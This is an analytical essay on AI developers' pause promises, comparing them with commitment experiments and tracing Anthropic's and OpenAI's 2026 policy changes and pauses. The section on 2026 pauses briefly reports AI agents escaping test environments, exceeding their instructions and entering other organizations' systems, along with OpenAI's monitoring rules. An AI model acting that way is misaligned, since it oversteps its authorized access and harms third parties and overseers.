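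The amendment exempted defense and related spending above 1 percent of national income from the limit. It also created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects and allowed the states to run small deficits.

Some of this was a response to new information. The legislators who passed the 2009 rule might well have included an exception for defense if they had foreseen a major war in Europe and an unreliable American ally. The infrastructure fund is harder to justify that way, because the poor state of Germany's railways and bridges was well known during the campaign. Politicians had the votes because of a real emergency, but the change they made went well beyond it.

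The need for two-thirds majorities gave other parties some leverage. The Greens, whose votes Merz needed, secured €100 billion of the fund for climate measures. But hardly anyone with a vote stood to lose, because the cost fell mainly on future taxpayers. The state governments had to consent, and the amendment gave them money and permission to borrow.

If a company's managers expected a stricter board after the next shareholders' meeting, they could use the same maneuver and ask the outgoing directors to loosen the pause rule beforehand. A charter could prevent this by requiring two successive boards to approve any weakening, much as Norway requires two parliaments to amend its constitution. But if both boards wanted the change, the requirement would only delay it.

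### When the promiser's own board can amend the rule

The limits that lasted best let a separate body or the public refuse what a ruler wanted, rather than only raising the number of votes required. The English king needed the consent of a separate body, which under the Whigs answered to people who would have lost money in a default. In Burkina Faso and Colombia, the public or a court could refuse the president. The German states could also have refused, but they gained from loosening the rule and consented.

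A pause promise that the company's own board can amend, as Anthropic's can with the RSP, has neither protection. Suppose a board has nine members and needs six votes to weaken the promise. If the chief executive and the investors choose all nine, they only have to persuade six people they selected. Requiring eight votes would make little difference if all the directors wanted the June launch.

An outside party with a veto would be more useful if it stood to lose from a weaker rule. One candidate would be an insurer that had agreed to pay for accidents caused by the company's models. The company could still buy the insurer's consent with a higher premium, as the German government won over the states. But the insurer would charge more for a more dangerous change, which is some improvement on a board that can approve any change for free. No insurer could cover a catastrophe, though, so it would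 have little reason to charge for the worst risks.

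## Experiments on people who bind themselves

Economists have run randomized experiments on bets in which smokers stake money that they will quit. Such a bet binds only the smoker, whereas Elster came to think that constitutions mostly bind other people.

### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin 2006) describes an experiment in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients a savings account that stayed locked until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, and 202 clients (28 percent) opened it. A year later, average balances in the group chosen for the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, a difference equal to about four-fifths of the group's starting balance.

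The lock may not explain all of the increase in savings. Bank staff visited a third group and encouraged them to save, but did not offer them the locked account. The average gain over this group was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the share of people whose balances rose was about 6 percentage points higher among those offered the account. Half of the locked accounts never received a second deposit. Of the 62 clients who had locked their money until they reached a set amount, only six reached it within the year. But of the 110 date-locked accounts that matured in that time, clients left their money in 109.

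Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher contract. A Philippine bank offered 781 smokers an account in which to deposit money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. The bank refunded those who passed and gave the other deposits to charity. Only 83 smokers (11 percent) signed. They deposited about $11 on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Two-thirds of them failed the test and lost their money.

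Smokers knew the date of that test weeks ahead and could pass by abstaining for a few days, so the researchers gave everyone a surprise test after a year. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which 9 to 15 percent passed. A developer that schedules its own danger tests could similarly prepare for them.

The people who signed can't account for the whole gain. In the largest wave of the experiment, 24 percent of the signers who took the surprise test passed it, compared with 18 percent of those who had turned the contract down and 14 percent of the control group. Even if none of the signers would have quit otherwise, there were too few of them to explain much more than half of the gap between everyone offered the contract and the control group. The offer may have prompted some people to quit without signing,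 or the rest of the gap may be due to chance. Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online.

### Penalties that are too small

*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) tested a savings account that let people choose their own penalty. Another Philippine bank offered 423 people the account, which required regular deposits and fined anyone who fell three installments behind. Savers had to set the fine at 150 pesos or more, or at least 250 for larger goals. Of the 114 people who accepted, 80 percent chose the minimum. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three times the increase from a locked account in the same study. But 55 percent of those who signed up defaulted and lost about a day's wage.

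More than half of the defaults happened immediately after the account opened, and most clients either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. Bad luck would have spread the defaults over several months. John suspects that the clients who defaulted had chosen fines too small to overcome their temptation to spend.

John's model shows how this happens. Suppose that saving means giving up 600 pesos of spending today for something worth 800 pesos later, and that when the day comes the saver multiplies later benefits by β, a number below 1. Leaving aside the risk of losing her income, she will save only if the fine is at least

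600 − 800β

Suppose β is 0.5 but she expects it to be 0.7. She needs a fine of 200 pesos to make her save, but thinks 40 is enough. She accepts the bank's minimum fine of 150, spends the money anyway and pays the fine. A minimum of 200 would have made her save, whereas raising it from 40 to 150 only increases the amount she loses when she fails.

A developer can make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the developer would lose 6 by pausing and 4 in reputation by breaking its promise, so a device had to add a penalty of more than 2. Managers who expected to lose only 5 by pausing might choose a penalty of 1.5. When the trigger came, they would keep training and lose the 1.5 as well as the 4 in reputation.

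John also collected results from other experiments, some of which appear below.

| What people committed to | Share who signed | Share of signers who followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a nicotine test | 11% | 34% | The deposit |
| Never going 14 days without visiting a gym | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Making regular savings deposits | 27% | 45% | 150 to 300 pesos |
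| Meeting a daily data-entry target | 36% | 97% | Half the day's pay |

The data-entry workers whom Kaur and colleagues studied are the exception. The researchers set a large penalty, and the workers chose modest targets. This suggests that a pause promise might hold better if it covered only a few clear dangers and somebody outside the company set the penalty. However, a worker who picks an easy target gives up little, and a company could likewise pick a trigger it never expects to reach.

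### What signing a contract reveals

If only people who understood their own weakness signed such contracts, signing one would be encouraging. Ashraf and colleagues found some support for that premise. Women who were impatient about money now but patient about money later were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the locked account, although there was no clear difference among men.

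Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, cast doubt on the idea. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. Nobody gains money by choosing the second option, yet 64 percent chose it for a target of 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16. The shares for the two easier targets are higher than in any of the Philippine experiments, perhaps because the money at risk came from the researchers.

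The researchers also offered the members contracts that paid $80 only if they went to the gym less often. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, depending on the target. About half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, which is hard to explain as self-control. Some probably misjudged what the contracts were worth, or felt they ought to say yes. Mistakes like these can make demand look higher than it is. If 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time, 14 percent will sign.

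Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit contract went to the gym about 3.5 more times. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who chose a contract ended up $8 to $19 worse off on average, because many missed the target and others crowded their visits into the last days. When the researchers showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go, fewer chose contracts to exercise more.

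John similarly found that, among savers with inconsistent preferences, those more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to sign a commitment contract, but those who did sign chose larger fines and defaulted less. The number of companies that signed the Seoul commitments is therefore weak evidence that any of them had thought hard about the day a pause would be triggered. A company that refuses to sign a contract with a large penalty may be reckless, or it may have estimated the cost of a pause more honestly than those that signed.

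### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

A woman with bipolar disorder may know from experience that when she becomes manic she will feel wonderful, spend her savings and refuse treatment. While she is well, she can write a psychiatric Ulysses contract, also called a self-binding directive, in which she authorizes doctors to treat her despite that refusal and describes the signs that should bring the contract into force.

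Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed British people with bipolar disorder in 2017, and 82 percent of the 565 who explained their views in writing favored such directives. Most of the supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. In a 2006 study of about 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues found that between 66 and 77 percent, depending on the city, would want an advance directive if someone helped them write it, but only 4 to 13 percent had one.

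Most randomized trials have tested plans in which patients record their wishes for a future crisis without binding themselves to accept treatment. In an English trial of 160 patients, published in 2004, hospitals detained 13 percent of those with a plan and 27 percent of the others. An English trial of 569 patients in 2013 found almost no difference (18 percent against 20), and its researchers reported that some clinics had not carried out the planning properly. In a French trial of 394 patients, published in 2022, people who had experienced mental illness helped patients write their directives. Hospitals admitted 27 percent of these patients against their will within a year, compared with 40 percent of the control group. Such plans may help when staff take them seriously, but these trials can't show whether a directive that overrides a patient's refusal does more good than harm.

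Dutch law has recognized self-binding directives since 2008. When the circumstances a patient described in her directive seem to have arisen, a psychiatrist who is not treating her examines her, and a judge decides whether to authorize treatment. The patient can't cancel the directive by saying she feels fine.

The examining psychiatrist still has to tell an illness from a change of mind, much as outsiders have to tell whether a developer has given in to temptation or learned that its threshold was wrong. The psychiatrist has an advantage because the patient has usually been manic before and can describe how it begins, whereas a frontier developer writing its first pause promise has no such history.

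### What it costs to break a public promise

Most pause promises carry no deposit, so a company mainly risks its standing with the people who heard the promise. Political scientists have studied this kind of risk, called an audience cost, in international crises. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down hurts a leader more at home the longer the public confrontation lasts, and the leader who would lose more at home is less likely to back down. Fearon therefore expected democracies to make more believable threats than dictatorships.

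History is a poor test of this theory, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid threats they might not carry out. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments instead. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. About a third of respondents disapproved of the president who had promised to stay out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the empty threat, a difference of roughly 16 percentage points.

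Tomz found a larger political penalty when the president backed down after fighting had begun. But as Trager and Vavreck (2011) note in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, he found no evidence that presidents could increase the penalty before fighting began. If the same is true of company leaders, repeating a pause promise more forcefully may not make it much more binding.

It is also unclear what the respondents were punishing. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) reports an experiment in which Americans disapproved of leaders who backed down even when those leaders were foreign, so concern for their own country's reputation can't be the only reason. It also argues that the usual comparison in these experiments exaggerates audience costs.

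*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, warning of "grave consequences" without naming a date or an action. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier statement. The paper found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat.

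Leaders who backed down had many excuses. They could argue that the threat had not covered what the opponent did, that some token gesture had already fulfilled it, or that action would come later. A developer could similarly argue that its promise did not cover this kind of model, that its temporary safeguards were good enough, or that it would pause before the next release.

These studies concern threats to act, whereas a pause promise commits someone to hold back. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested both kinds of commitment with about 2,200 Americans. Some read about a president who threatened to intervene in a war and then stayed out, and others read about one who promised to stay out and then sent troops. Both presidents lost support, but the one who had promised to stay out lost less.

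Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information. Levendusky and Horowitz had found in earlier work that this excuse reduces the penalty for an empty threat, and Levy and colleagues found that it could increase support. The excuse helped less when the president had promised to stay out. A company that breaks a pause promise might therefore face a fairly small penalty, but have more trouble justifying the reversal. This inference is tentative, since people may judge a product launch quite differently from a war.

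### From one person to a company

In the savings and smoking experiments, the person who gave in lost her own money. At an AI company, managers decide whether to keep training, but shareholders pay most of any fine. A penalty taken from the managers' own shares would be more like the smoker's deposit, though the board could later make up the loss with a bonus.

Having many people involved can also help a company keep its promise. A smoker decides alone whether to have a cigarette, but a company may have researchers who joined because of the promise and will object, resign or tell a journalist if managers break it.

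Fifty-five percent of John's savers broke their commitments despite a fine of about a day's wage. For a company that takes in $10 billion a year, a day's revenue is about $27 million, far above the maximum fine under California's SB 53. The savers also had no rivals, so even a fine large enough to hold them to their commitments might be too small for a company about to lose its lead.

The companies also decide for themselves what excuses them from a promise, as Anthropic did when it cited its competitors in February 2026. The smokers could not do this, because a bank technician read the test strip and any trace of nicotine counted as a failure. Both savings experiments allowed emergency withdrawals, but in Ashraf and colleagues' version, a client had to bring a hospital bill to claim an illness in the family or a death certificate to claim a death. Nobody made an emergency withdrawal in the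 first six months of either experiment.

A pause promise could have a similar escape clause, with a report from an outside examiner instead of a hospital bill. But a developer could gain billions by finding a friendly examiner, while the savers had only a few dollars to gain by forging a document, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the examiner.

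## Anthropic's pause promise, from 2023 to its withdrawal in 2026

Anthropic changed the terms of its pause promise several times before withdrawing the promise in February 2026, whereas a Philippine saver who had locked her account could not change the terms when she wanted the money. Anthropic published each version and gave reasons for most of the changes, which makes this the best-documented case of an AI company trying to bind itself.

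### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, when no other company had a safety framework. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organization GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place before a model needed them. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

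The 2023 version said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. The second version, of October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic would decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent.

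Anthropic was also free to rewrite the promise. Under the current rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Under Clayton and Schaab's rule, by contrast, a central bank must wait a full period before a looser target applies.

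### Adjustments before the rewrite

Anthropic made its first major revision in October 2024. It had promised a full round of tests every three months, and it reported at the time that it had finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was well short of the threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

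On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month, it put ASL-3 protections into effect for the first time. Anthropic's explanation, in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is plausible. It said that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. But Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take this explanation on trust, because it relaxed the standard just before having to meet it.

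Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and later one for models that could help a state develop weapons.

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to one of the research thresholds, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10 the company reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

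### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

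The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can dramatically accelerate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer have security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves. For its own such models, it plans ambitious security research and complete logs of its critical development work, but it does not promise to reach that level of security. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

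Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the reports, due every three to six months, the company has to assess the danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The roadmap lists dated goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments".

An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The table gives them as they stood in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

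| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
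| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is probably the situation Anthropic is most likely to face. Amodei estimates that the leading companies are close together, so clear evidence that no rival is near will be rare. The promise to keep up with careful competitors no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

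If two companies both made the second commitment, each could race while waiting for strong evidence that the other was safe. Kalai and colleagues' flexible lawyers avoid this trap.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 8, 2026. Version 3.1 added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 redefined the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools only keep progress from slowing.

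### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He has a personal stake in the company's success because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But his defense of the change is more detailed than the official one, and parts of it are unflattering to the company.

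People at Anthropic generally understood the old policy's higher levels to require protection against theft by state-backed programs, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build it in time without pausing, possibly for years.

This put pressure on the people who judged the models. If they found that a model had crossed a higher threshold, the company would have had to stop or slow down, so everyone had a strong reason to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky did not think his colleagues had made any unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure himself and expected it to grow.

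He also argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would help less careful companies, because some developers close behind would treat it as a chance to catch up and would find it easier to hire and raise money. He did not regard the race as a coordination problem. The earlier games assumed that both companies preferred a joint pause. If he means that some rivals would rather race together than pause together, even a well-designed conditional promise won't persuade them to pause.

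Karnofsky's strongest argument is that a company may have to pause before it has evidence that would persuade others. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that its models were unlikely to help novices make weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, it could not show that the risk was high either. A company that paused as soon as it could no longer show that the risk was low would have little evidence to offer a skeptical legislator, and Karnofsky expected it to look alarmist. A pause is therefore less likely to work as a warning to governments, at least for dangers that take this long to measure.

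Karnofsky credited the old policy with prompting work on safeguards. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons, and many departments had to cooperate to keep them running. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make models harder to steal. He thought that most of this happened because Anthropic's leaders had publicly declared a goal and staff would have been embarrassed to miss it, and that goals without a pause attached could therefore work nearly as well.

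That is hard to judge from the old policy, since Anthropic did the work while it was still promising to pause. The Roadmap offers a somewhat better test. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set out to build a method that would find weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic therefore met a goal that carried no penalty, but it had chosen its goals partly because they were achievable, much as the data-entry workers chose modest targets and nearly always met them.

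### What the critics say Anthropic broke

Critics reply that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Oliver Habryka, who has often criticized the company, recalled that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast. Some had presented it as the firm commitment to hold the company to, unlike vaguer assurances that it would not push AI capabilities forward. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the policy in public, answered that he had said only that it was clear about where the lines were, not that they could never move.

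Other critics said that people had chosen jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the false impression but had seen few specific examples of anyone relying on it. Such examples would be hard to collect, since researchers seldom record which of several reasons made them take a job. Anyone who did rely on the promise acted before it was tested, as wage-setters do.

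The most basic complaint is that a promise commits its maker to nothing if the maker can revise it at will. In practice, the RSP was not that easy to revise. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took him a year because he had to persuade colleagues. But outsiders could not see that resistance or count on it next time.

The change is significant even though the 2024 version already had an exception. That version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, but Anthropic then had to acknowledge the overall danger. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to pass a threshold without such safeguards. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and justifies continuing partly by pointing to competitors, its Risk Report must still explain this and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage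 regulation.

Karnofsky's point about pressure on the judges could also support keeping the pause but letting outsiders decide whether a model is dangerous. They might be less reluctant than a company's staff to reach a finding that would trigger a pause. Karnofsky considered outside review valuable but experimental, because few organizations had both the expertise and enough independence from Anthropic. That was a fair objection in February 2026, but it is a reason to build such organizations and justifies doing without them only temporarily.

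### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own models added little to the danger. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover models the company uses only internally and explain its decisions to continue.

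But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An announcement that the company had paused would have alarmed people more than a worrying report will. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it could have made cheap but firm commitments, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

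They were not more worried partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If other well-informed readers felt the same, the promise had little credibility with them to begin with, and it mainly misled people who had not read the footnote.

### Exceptions in other companies' promises

Other companies have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In its revised framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic made much the same change a year later but drew far more criticism because it had promised more.

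The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

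In the Seoul commitments of 2024, Anthropic and other companies promised to stop if risks exceeded their own thresholds. The commitments make no exception for what competitors do, so version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with them. But signatories may revise their approaches, and nobody has the power to enforce the commitments.

### The threshold arrives

On November 10, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had reached the threshold for automated research (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold is a revised version of one in the old policy, which Karnofsky had expected to require a pause or slowdown. The company based its finding on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though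 it called that judgment uncertain.

Outsiders had suspected this earlier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review and saw only the public evidence.

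These events give Karnofsky's argument about pressure some support. Without an automatic pause, Anthropic declared a threshold met before it had seen a model that clearly met it. But a company selling shares also has a legal duty to tell investors about serious risks, which may have mattered more than the new policy. Outsiders also raised the possibility before Anthropic did, so Anthropic still had some reason to be cautious about declaring the threshold met, even after the pause was removed.

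They also show the limits of replacing a promise with transparency. METR saw confidential data and published its main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

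### Temptation, new information or rivalry

New information explains part of the change. Anthropic learned that its tests could leave a model's danger unresolved for months, which is a good reason to replace precise thresholds with broader arguments. But it did not learn that its models were safer than it had feared. Most of what it cited concerned the burden of keeping the promise and the behavior of others, and much of that was not new. Karnofsky had doubted from the start that a company could protect its models from the most capable states if powerful AI arrived soon, and he said the poor prospects for regulation were not a very recent realization.

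The timing is consistent with temptation. Anthropic relaxed a security standard in the month it first had to meet it, and dropped the pause promise two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out one of its thresholds. The company had benefited from the promise for more than two years and withdrew it as the burden of keeping it became apparent, which is the pattern Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts. But Karnofsky had started pushing for the rewrite a year earlier. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November, which a company that had simply lost its willingness to stop would not have done.

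The record best supports rivalry as the explanation for the withdrawal. Anthropic gave that reason, and it fits the part of the promise the company kept. Anthropic still promises to delay a model when it has a clear lead and could therefore pause without being overtaken by a competitor. A company that only wanted to be rid of the promise would have had little reason to keep that part, although it would seldom apply if clear leads are rare.

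However, rivalry does not explain why the remaining promises are so vague. A company that would gladly stop if its competitors did has a strong reason to say exactly what they would have to do. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic knows too little about its rivals' models and safeguards to promise anything precise. That may be true, but vague terms also make it easier for a company to continue if it is tempted to.

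Rivalry therefore seems to explain most of the case, and temptation some of it. Outsiders can't measure how much temptation contributed, because a close rival also increases what Anthropic would lose by stopping. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by that date. If the framework states the terms on which Anthropic would slow down alongside its competitors, and how each could check on the others, the rivalry explanation will become considerably more convincing.

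## The pauses and slowdown pledges of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI did so after a series of incidents in which its AI agents escaped test environments or exceeded their instructions and got into other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic said no incident prompted its delay. Only one pause, OpenAI's hold on a model called Astra, clearly followed from a written promise.

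### OpenAI's partial pause in August

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets danger thresholds for several kinds of ability, the highest of which is "Critical". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level to give itself time to develop further safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused parts of its work on the model and told the White House about the delay. A White House official called the notice voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

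On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This method improves a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, as did any work on Astra that met new security rules.

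OpenAI had never paused development over safety before Astra, and the hold roughly matched what its framework required. This is the best evidence so far that a pause promise can lead a company to stop. But OpenAI cited both the earlier incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, so it may have done much the same without the promise.

The promise also let OpenAI decide when the pause was over. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the company had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI started releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, about a month after the hold began, and still rated it Critical. Outsiders had little basis for judging whether the new safeguards were good enough. In August Forlini noted that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the incident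 that prompted many of those safeguards.

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much. It did estimate that ongoing monitoring of its models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work uses.

One of the new rules is close to an automatic trigger. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default under uncertainty is therefore to pause, whereas most safety frameworks leave managers free to continue. Following the rule probably causes little disruption because it stops a single run only for as long as an investigation takes. The rule also relies on OpenAI's own staff to make the decision.

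### The halt in September and the delayed model

In late September, OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models after further incidents. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). No earlier promise appears to have required this halt, and the condition for ending it was OpenAI's own confidence in its safeguards.

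Training resumed on October 1, so the halt lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI said it had tightened security, cut off internet access and fixed flaws found while testing its defenses. But it did not announce the restart until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the assurance game, a pause reassures a rival only while the rival can see it, and a rival that had stopped training because OpenAI did could have waited three weeks for a company that was already training again.

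Outside evaluators had some access. The day before that announcement, METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

On September 28, during the halt, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which OpenAI had set itself. The company announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so it had political as well as technical reasons to look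 careful.

### The statements of September 12

Two weeks before that delay, the leaders of four competing AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Amodei was the first, with an essay published on the morning of September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI's growing ability to build its successors was speeding up progress, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He said pacing did not mean halting training.

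*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recorded the replies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now runs the former xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

The four men made very different commitments, as the table shows.

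| | What he committed his company to | What he asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees | Shared safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, with government help, and agreements with countries such as China |
| Altman | Giving evaluators similar access | Federal safety standards |
| Musk | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
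| Hassabis | Nothing specific | Further work on the details |

None of them promised to slow down by a stated amount or by a stated date. Evaluators working inside a company could make a later promise easier to check, but their presence does not slow training.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, pointed to this gap the same night and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. Sacks had also spent the day highlighting the argument that a slowdown would let foreign rivals catch up, so he was testing the companies' sincerity more than recommending a policy.

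Altman accepted part of the challenge. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that he had written in August that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he said in September the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Amodei put more weight on coordination, warning that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

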